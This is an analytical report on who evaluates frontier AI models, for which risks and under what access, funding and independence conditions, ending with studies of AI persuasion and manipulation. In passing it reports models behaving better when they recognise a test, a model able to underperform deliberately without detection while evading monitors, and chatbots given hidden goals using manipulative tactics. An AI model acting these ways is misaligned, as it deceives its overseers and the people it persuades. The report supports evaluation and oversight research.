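# AI risk domains that lack a specialist independent evaluator

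## Who tests frontier AI models, and for what

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of a product built on one. The tester gives the model questions, tasks or staged situations, records what it does and scores the result. Developers, the companies that train and release models, run evaluations throughout their work and let some outsiders test their strongest models, known as frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff for these at a year behind the state of the art. Outside testers concentrate on a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and give far less attention to much else that people fear from advanced AI.

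### What the tests measure

Testers usually measure either a model's capability or its propensity. Capability is what the model can do when pushed to do its best. Irregular, a cybersecurity company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 226 hacking challenges on real, current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Propensity is how often a model does something in given conditions. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted the flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

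A model may be capable of a dangerous task that its released version refuses to do. Around the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests for biological risk, asked the model to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. A variant without trained refusals found a way past one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts, though the method was already known and would be awkward for a criminal to use. The version that OpenAI meant to launch refused the task outright, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Testing only the launch version would have revealed nothing about the capability, while testing only the variant would have overstated what an ordinary user could get out of the product.

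Propensity is probably harder to measure than capability, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Evaluators raise this concern in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Capability scores can also be distorted. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

A score means little without a threat model, which is a stated path from what a model can do to a specific harm. METR, a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, used three when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. In one, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise sets off a rapid "intelligence explosion", and the acceleration causes or worsens other risks. That path gives the tester something to measure (skill at AI research) and a level at which to start worrying. Brundage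 and colleagues found that developers and evaluators typically don't publish substantive threat models. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell what harm a score is evidence about.

Developers tie test results to decisions through a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what it does when a model reaches them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. This level means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, both for the public product and for internal use. Several rivals have comparable policies, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists five such documents,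 all dated between April and September 2025.

Most results reach the public in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics ranging from the protection of teenage users to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and includes tests that OpenAI ran with an outside organisation, Gray Swan. But the developer writes the card and decides how much of the outside testers' work to include. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers.

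### Developers, contractors, third parties and governments

A developer's own staff do most of the testing. They know the model best and have far more computing power and specialised tools than any outsider. But they work for a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

When a developer's staff lack a skill, the developer can hire a contractor, such as a virologist, to build a test for internal use. The contractor brings expertise but works to the developer's brief. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or practices and is not controlled by the developer. Both may receive money from the developer. SecureBio states in its published principles that it asks developers to cover its costs in some engagements, accepts no funding in others, and discloses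 which arrangement applies. It bases its claim to independence on choosing the methods, controlling the analysis and never letting payment depend on the results.

The best-known government institutes that test AI models are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Governments tend to test for risks that match their national priorities and security expertise. They coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which nine countries and the European Union set up in November 2024 under an earlier name.

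The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, sorts outside assessments by function. In *confirmation*, an outsider checks the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning a test or by asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or just knowledge of general microbiology. In *robustness* work, the outsider brings its own methods, which can include attacks on the model's safeguards. In *supplementation*, the outsider lends expertise or extra hands, as a contractor does. The Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them. In its account, developers choose the timing and depth, and assessors receive only the minimum information necessary.

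Brundage and colleagues go much further and propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest. They and the Forum mainly disagree about whom the work is for. The Forum mostly describes outsiders who help a developer make better decisions, while Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to give customers, insurers and governments a reason to believe the developer. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Forum's members are the companies that would be audited, and the paper was co-written by staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that might well carry out the audits.

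### The main evaluators in late 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the non-profits and government institutes testing frontier models had only a few hundred dedicated staff in total. The UK institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, had 15 to 20 people. METR had around 35, according to a September 2026 profile in Business Standard. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and it is best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete by itself. SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe's *2025 in Review* (2026). Several of these organisations may test the same new model. Irregular and SecureBio both tested GPT-6 Astra, and so did the UK institute and Apollo Research, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*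 (2026), a note by the consultancy Futurum Group.

| Evaluator | Speciality | Recent work or standing | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomy | Risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Business Standard, September 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Deception | Pilots with deeper access than most evaluators get | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| SecureBio | Biology | Pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio, mid-2026 |
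| Irregular | Cyber attack | Three suites of hacking tests on GPT-6 Astra | Irregular, 2026 |
| Transluce | White-box tests, which look inside the model | Founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Whether safeguards withstand attack | Assesses resistance to jailbreaks | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | State body, several risks | Publishes more on its methods and findings than its counterparts | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
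| US CAISI | State body, several risks | Pre-release tests, with far fewer resources than the UK institute | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |

Unlike the other private evaluators, Transluce and FAR.AI specialise in a technique rather than a risk domain. A tool for looking inside a model, or a good method of attacking safeguards, could in principle work in any domain. But someone still has to know which harm to look for and what it would look like in a transcript, as a virologist would for a pathogen.

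### How an assessment comes about

An outside assessment with privileged access requires the developer's consent, because no law currently obliges a developer to admit an evaluator. The two sides then sign a contract. Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these contracts case by case and in confidence, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access or the right to publish. This secrecy makes the finding hard to check. Where they had no published source, Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience, which is at least first-hand, since several of them work at evaluators.

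Evaluators get different degrees of access to a model. Most get black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs, as an ordinary user can. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the notes it produces while reasoning. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the whole model, including its numerical weights. A developer can also share documents, training data or a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks trained refusals. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests, which is generous access by current standards. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which access went beyond tests through the ordinary software interface, some internal documents, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, company attestations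 and one staff interview.

Outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research told NPR. OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio received four, after reducing the scope of its assessment. Independent evaluations often need at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted through their association, the AI Evaluator Forum. A software fault or a tight limit on queries can use up much of a four-day test, and Brundage and colleagues report that both are routine.

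Deeper access to a model can limit an evaluator's freedom to publish. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can mark confidential business information for redaction, but it doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings. METR accepted a stricter condition for GPT-5. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report because METR had received sensitive information. METR said this was true of no other report on its website.

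All of these terms favour the model's owner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may discourage harsh findings. Under a plan from September 2026, Anthropic would give embedded evaluators from the consultancy Accenture employee-like access. This would change how much outsiders see, but Anthropic would still be the one inviting them.

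### The risks that the rules name

The nearest thing to an official list of what needs testing is European. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it and complies gains a presumption that it conforms to the EU's AI Act. Appendix 1.4 of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) names four systemic risks, as the analysis by ALLAI (2025) sets out:

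- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, usually shortened to CBRN
- loss of control, where people can no longer monitor or correct an AI system, or the system resists their attempts
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must always assess these four risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Each developer compiles its own list of these other risks through a process the Code prescribes, so a risk outside the four is assessed only if the developer identifies it.

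The Code also asks signatories for independent external evaluation, but only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. On this reading, if no outside evaluator specialises in a risk, the developer can assess it alone and still comply with the Code. Private evaluators specialise in biology, cyber offence and loss of control (METR and Apollo Research cover the last). The Code gives harmful manipulation the same standing as these risks, but none of the six private evaluators in the table specialises in it. None specialises in nuclear or radiological risk either, although Brundage and colleagues count nuclear risk among the main subjects of outside tests that draw on non-public information.

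Their own proposal is broader than the Code in some respects. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and what the authors call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The proposal is limited to harms that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do. It therefore excludes structural risks, such as the slow loss of human skills or the transformation of the economy, although the authors do not oppose auditing for them. By their reading, two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not cover emergent social phenomena.

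## When a risk domain lacks a specialist evaluator

Under the EU's Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if it finds no qualified assessor. The European think tank interface wants the Code to allow this only after a four-week search. Under either rule, someone has to decide who counts as qualified. California took a first step towards deciding this in September 2026, when it passed SB 813. The law lets organisations earn a state designation as independent verifiers of AI by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A competent consultancy could probably meet those criteria without having tested a frontier model.

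### Five tests

Deciding whether a risk domain has a specialist evaluator takes a stricter standard. A specialist evaluator, in the sense used here, passes five tests:

1. Standing staff. People with expertise in the domain test models for this risk year after year, rather than for the length of one paper or contract.
2. Own instruments. The organisation builds or controls its tests, so it can keep the answers secret and revise the tests when models outgrow them.
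3. Access to unreleased models. It sees models early enough for the developer to delay a release or add safeguards.
4. Independence. It chooses its methods, and no developer can block an unwelcome finding.
5. Repeated published assessments. It applies comparable tests to successive models and publishes the results, so that outsiders can see a trend.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, requiring autonomy of judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to sustain the work. They note that an evaluator may have one of these without the others. For example, it might be free to publish whatever it likes but depend on computing power it could lose next year.

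The five tests apply to an organisation's record rather than to each report. METR's report on GPT-5 fails the fourth test because it needed OpenAI's approval, but it was an exception in METR's record.

SecureBio qualifies as a specialist independent evaluator in biology, though the case for its independence is less straightforward. According to its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, three staff members with a combined 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience in virology and microbiology spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of the model. The team had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off.

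SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on practical matters such as why an experiment went wrong. Developers also use SecureBio's tests, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists three among those that one developer reported in a system card. A test loses its value once its questions leak into training data. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks private, adds marker text that reveals leaks, and reports only summary scores, which makes it harder for a developer to train towards particular questions.

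SecureBio runs the same tests on successive models. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. That was about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies.

SecureBio's independence is in doubt. Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio and its AI team, report a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, but SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers. In 2025 it gave developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their training data, and they built several frontier models with that help. SecureBio may therefore end up testing models it helped make safer, which would mean partly judging its own work. METR, by comparison, is funded by donations, although companies give it model access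 and free usage.

Adan and colleagues code philanthropic grants as money the evaluator controls for the funded period, and a company's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

SecureBio has, however, published results that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, its client. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. This is decent evidence that the client relationship hasn't stopped SecureBio from publishing unfavorable findings. It doesn't rule out subtler pressure, because outsiders don't know which tests an evaluator decided not to run.

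### Three hard cases

Universities can publish dozens of papers a year on a risk while nobody tests each new model for it. The papers may contain excellent tests, and the researchers may be more independent than any contractor. But researchers get credit for new methods and very little for rerunning an existing test on a new model. Most academics also work with models that are already public, so their findings come after the developer has decided to release the model.

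A lack of funding and computing power is another obstacle. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), rigorous outside evaluation is concentrated in a handful of organisations because others lack specialised expertise, computing infrastructure and reproducible methods. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that teams that designed their own tests were at most partly independent if others controlled the computing power, data, funding or model access.

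The same division of labour exists between governments. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Kenya's contribution doesn't establish that it could repeat the exercise alone.

A domain that has research papers but no standing tester lacks a specialist evaluator. The papers still suggest that somebody could build the tests, and they make the tests easier to build.

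A generalist with one project in the domain is harder to classify. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that a consortium led by FAR.AI, which specialises in attacking AI safeguards, had won a European Commission contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The announcement lists only biological tasks for SecureBio and names the other members without listing any tasks for them. A quick survey of the field might still count nuclear and radiological risk as covered, because both are in the title of the work FAR.AI will lead for three years. FAR.AI would become a specialist in nuclear risk if it hired people who know the subject, built tests with them and kept both after the contract ended. A contract can be the start of that. Mueller and Donoughe describe their own field as having grown out of "a set of bespoke projects".

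A broad label such as "CBRN" can also mislead. It groups four kinds of weapon that require different expertise, so a strong evaluator for one of them can make the whole category look covered.

A state laboratory that keeps its results secret might have weapons scientists test every new model against classified knowledge. It would have permanent staff and instruments that no private body could match, and a developer may well give it early access. It would be independent of the developer, though perhaps not of a government that wants to buy the model. It would fail the fifth test, possibly because secrecy law forbids it to publish anything.

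Under the five tests, this laboratory isn't a specialist evaluator, even though its work may protect people better than a published report would. Outsiders can't tell the domain it tests from one that everybody neglects. Partial disclosure would help. The UK AI Security Institute summarises an argument by its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly while withholding details that could enable misuse. A laboratory could disclose less than that but still publish the name of the model, the dates of the test and whether the developer changed anything afterwards. If it publishes none of this, outsiders can report only that they found no specialist evaluator.

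### Absence and gap

A domain has an absence when no organisation that passes the five tests works in it. A gap in coverage is an absence that ought to be filled, because an evaluator would be worth its cost. People often infer a gap from an absence alone, and evaluators have an obvious interest in doing so. For a related reason, Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks warrant regulation. They want to head off worries that evaluators' own ideology or priorities will determine the choice.

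The lack of a specialist evaluator is harmless in some cases because no outside evaluator is needed. Kalkar and colleagues first ask whether a given use of AI needs evaluation at all, and then whether an outsider has to do it. A company that uses a model to draft emails may need only the developer's own tests, while a company that uses the same model to screen job applicants may need an independent check. They conclude that the need depends on the context of deployment rather than on the model alone. This conclusion fits hiring software better than weapons, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous in any product where a malicious user can reach that ability.

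Other absences are harmless because a government tests better than a private body could. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four possible builders of a test: a government institute alone, an institute with contractors, an outside body with a grant, and the developer. They first identify who has the expertise, classified information, model access and money that the test requires, then consider who among them would be quickest and who has the right incentives. A developer's conflict of interest matters less if a public body could detect a bad test.

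They work through two examples from biology and recommend different evaluators for each. They assign the first test to government institutes because it may require classified data. In this test, testers with deep access to a model's workings attack it to find out whether it can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The second test measures how much a model helps people with information that is already public. It requires subject expertise but no secrets, so they recommend that public bodies fund several outside organisations, and perhaps oblige developers to build tests too. They give the same advice for tests of hacking ability that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

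Leaving the work to the government therefore makes sense for particular tests, but seldom for a whole domain. Government testing would make the lack of a specialist independent evaluator harmless only if nearly every worthwhile test required secrets. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that private bodies can't work with the most sensitive material, but they warn against overestimating how often clearances are necessary. They add that a government institute could lose its budget and become a single point of failure. The group includes staff of SecureBio, Apollo Research and the UK institute, so both private and public testers helped divide the work. Their memo is strictly about who should build tests rather than who should run them, although they consider that boundary blurry.

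Government testing can also fill part of an apparent gap, even if nobody planned it that way. The UK AI Security Institute tests for manipulation of people's beliefs, so persuasion gets some testing even though no private evaluator specializes in it.

### Why counting tests misleads

A quicker way to find gaps would be to count the tests in each domain and pick out the domains with the fewest. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues did such a count in *Bench-2-CoP* (August 2025). They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, the companies used. They selected five and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested, from a list of 22 in the EU's Code. The researchers then assigned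 the labels to the Code's four systemic risks.

| Risk in the Code | Labels counted | Share reported | Labels closest to the risk itself | Private specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving | None found |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities | SecureBio, for biology |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities | Irregular |
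| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight | METR, Apollo Research |

Manipulation is the best-tested risk and loss of control the worst-tested, judging by the shares. But manipulation is also the only one of the four without a private specialist, according to the last column.

Most of the 88.2% comes from Prandi and colleagues' decision to treat hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods) and discriminatory bias as components of manipulation. Those two account for about 94% of the manipulation labels. Most of the hallucination labels come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. A wrong answer to a factual question there counts as a hallucination, but getting a chemistry question wrong does not manipulate anyone. Only 642 labels, fewer than four in every thousand, concern manipulation itself.

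The arithmetic has problems too. The percentages are not strictly shares of the questions, because one question can carry several labels and the calculation divides the number of labels by the number of questions. The six benchmarks do add up to 194,955 questions, but the propensity labels alone number more than 200,000. Some labels also count towards two risks. The 1,353 for "lawlessness", for example, appear under both cyber offence and CBRN. There is also a trivial error, since 171,846 is 88.1% of 194,955, not 88.2%.

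Prandi and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. But a sample of that size would rarely contain any of the 17 CBRN questions, so the check provides little evidence about the rarest and most alarming categories. It also could not test the grouping of labels into risks, which was a matter of judgement because the Code provides no such mapping.

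The strangest omission is SecureBio. The paper lists its tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, yet the researchers left them out of the six benchmarks. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations, but explain that they wanted to examine what companies publicly offer as evidence. None of this undermines their main conclusion that a developer can't show that it complies with the Code by citing popular public benchmarks. But their count can't show which risk domains lack a specialist evaluator. One suite of Irregular's hacking tests is better evidence about cyber risk than any number of exam questions. The average success rate on that suite rose from 27% to 59% with GPT-6 Astra.

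### What an evaluator is worth

Telling a gap from an absence requires some estimate of what an evaluator would achieve. The following model is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. The yearly value of an evaluator is

V = p × L × d × a − C

where

- p is the chance in a given year that a model becomes dangerous in the domain
- L is the loss that timely action would then avert
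- d is the chance that the evaluator's tests detect the danger
- a is the chance that someone with the power to act does so because of the finding
- C is the evaluator's yearly cost

Suppose a risk domain has a 1% chance of danger and an avertable loss of $10 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. If the evaluator's tests detect the danger 30% of the time, and someone acts on 20% of the findings, the evaluator averts an expected 0.01 × $10 billion × 0.3 × 0.2 = $6 million. It costs $5 million, enough to pay 20 people $250,000 each, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost by $1 million.

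Suppose that people act on only 2% of the findings. The same staff run the same tests equally well, but the expected benefit falls to $0.6 million, and the evaluator loses $4.4 million a year. With the other numbers unchanged, it breaks even when a is about 17%. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the French government's evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test is meant to inform.

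The terms d and a should count only what the evaluator adds. If a secret state laboratory would already catch 90% of the dangers that a new evaluator could find, the evaluator's d falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and its benefit again drops to $0.6 million. The model therefore covers both cases in which the lack of a specialist evaluator is harmless, because there is little to find or because somebody else would find it. It also explains the five tests. Expert staff and good instruments raise d, early access raises L because there is still time to act, and independence and publication make it more likely that someone believes the finding and acts on it.

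Three of the four common explanations for missing evaluators imply that a term in the formula is small. If the risk is low, p or L is small. If the risk is hard to measure, d is small. If there are no clients, a is small, because a client is someone whose decision depends on the result. The fourth explanation, a lack of funders, doesn't change any term. The evaluator would be worth more than it costs, but the benefit is spread across the public, and no single beneficiary has reason to pay $5 million for it.

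When risk is low, measurability is poor or clients are missing, the value of an evaluator may fall below zero. Its absence is then not a gap, and funders are right to stay away. Under current conditions, the absence is a gap only if a lack of funders is the sole cause. However, research can raise d by producing better tests, and a law can raise a by creating clients. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers' catastrophic-risk assessments from 2028. If such a law raised a from 2% to 20% in some domain, an evaluator there would go from a waste of money to a reasonable purchase, even if its work stayed the same.

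The model leaves out a good deal, including false alarms. Suppose that in 2% of the years without a dangerous model the evaluator wrongly reports one, that someone again acts on 20% of reports, and that each resulting delay costs $500 million. False alarms then cost about $2 million a year, which is more than the $1 million surplus. A higher a also raises this cost, since people who take warnings seriously will take mistaken ones seriously too. The model also leaves out the opposite error, where a mistaken clean result leads a developer to relax safeguards it would otherwise have kept.

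Counting only the dangers an evaluator detects can leave out some of its benefits. A developer that expects outside tests may take more care before they begin, and an evaluator that finds nothing this year may still learn how to build a better test for next year.

The numbers are the weakest part of this calculation. Thurnherr and colleagues concede that the scale of specific AI risks needs more research before anyone can rank them. Even in biology, which has the best-developed private testing, Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how test scores translate into real-world risk, so nobody can yet put a firm figure on d. A tenfold change in any one of p, L, d or a is enough to reverse the answer. For some harms, such as the loss of a functioning democracy, people may not agree that L can be expressed in money at all.

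## Persuasion and manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only risk named in the EU's Code for which no private specialist was found. Researchers have still studied it a good deal. In one project, almost 77,000 people talked to chatbots set up to change their minds. Whether such research counts as testing for manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

A chatbot can talk a smoker into quitting by explaining the medical evidence, or frighten the same smoker into buying a useless supplement. Both are persuasion in the broad sense of influence meant to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by what happens to the person's reasoning. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, so it works only if the evidence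 holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation bypasses that examination by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate causing of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

The EU AI Act draws a narrower line, banning manipulative AI outright only under certain conditions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour enough to impair an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the company intended none of this. Transparent and accurate emotional appeals remain legal, as does misleading output caused by hallucination if the provider has warned users about it. This is another reason to doubt a count that classes hallucination as manipulation.

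Testers can't work with the legal definition directly, because causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead measure propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far its attempts change what people believe or do. They regard manipulative tactics as harmful even when they fail, because they undermine a person's ability to decide freely.

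### Google DeepMind's experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants recruited through crowd-working platforms. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a question as a number from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions, with about a third in each:

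- Explicit steering. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering. The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- Control. There was no chatbot. Participants turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side.

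Participants who talked to the model exchanged at least five messages with it. Everyone then gave a new number and got two chances to act on it, one involving their own money.

| Domain | View on the 0–100 scale | Action in principle | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
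| Finance | How to split a hypothetical sum between a stable and a risky fund | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two supplements | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues counted how many of the people who started out neutral or on the model's side moved further toward that side, and how many of those who started out opposed crossed the midpoint. They reported each result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards.

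The model was most effective in finance. Under both kinds of steering, more people strengthened their view, switched sides or staked their bonus than in the control condition. In public policy, both kinds of steering were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to sign the petition, but not at getting them to donate. In health, explicit steering made more people switch sides, but people who talked to the model under non-explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it duller to talk to, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The cards also worked unusually well in health, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users.

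Results differed between countries on every measure in every domain, and India stood out most. For example, Indian participants were more willing to act in the health and policy experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A trial in one country or domain is a poor guide to results in another.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model search Gemini's messages for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, sowing doubt about a person's surroundings, sowing doubt about their perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They did this only for public policy, where they had checked the judging model against human annotators. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of messages under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where Gemini had no instruction to manipulate.

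In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulation but did not significantly change any outcome. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not reliably predict whether it succeeds. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned outsiders or encouraged them to doubt their surroundings. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did.

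This is good evidence that a tester should measure propensity and efficacy separately, but weaker evidence that manipulation doesn't help. Each condition had only about 1,120 people per domain, so the study would often have missed a difference of less than six percentage points between two conditions, and the belief measures used only part of each group. The results for single tactics could also reflect reverse causation, since the model may have appealed to fear when it was already losing the argument.

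The control condition is also a problem. Unlike the other two conditions, it includes no conversation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of discussing a subject with an attentive partner. The effect of discussion is probably large. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and for another model the difference was 52%.

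### What makes a model persuasive

The 2025 study came from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and several other universities. Its three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference, in points on a 100-point scale, between their average agreement and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

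Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times more computing power adds 1.59 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different post-training (the tuning after basic training) differed by 3.50 points. Personalisation mattered even less than size. Giving models details about the participant, such as age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points on average.

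The instructions given to the model made more difference. The team tested eight prompts, including storytelling and appeals to the person's own moral values. The most effective prompt, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with roughly 0.3 points more persuasion.

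To make a chatbot more persuasive, they also trained a "reward model" on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and modify such a model, so testing new frontier models before release would not catch persuasive chatbots built this way.

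Greater persuasiveness came with some loss of accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive, because a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones.

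That finding shows a gap in the Google DeepMind measure of propensity. A model that wins an argument with many false statistics is manipulating people by Akbulut and colleagues' definition, because it misrepresents information. But none of their eight tactics covers ordinary factual falsehood, so their judging model could rate such a conversation as non-manipulative.

In the follow-up work, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can beat skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. They did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The comparison group this time had a neutral chat with GPT-4o.

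The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a three-week persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
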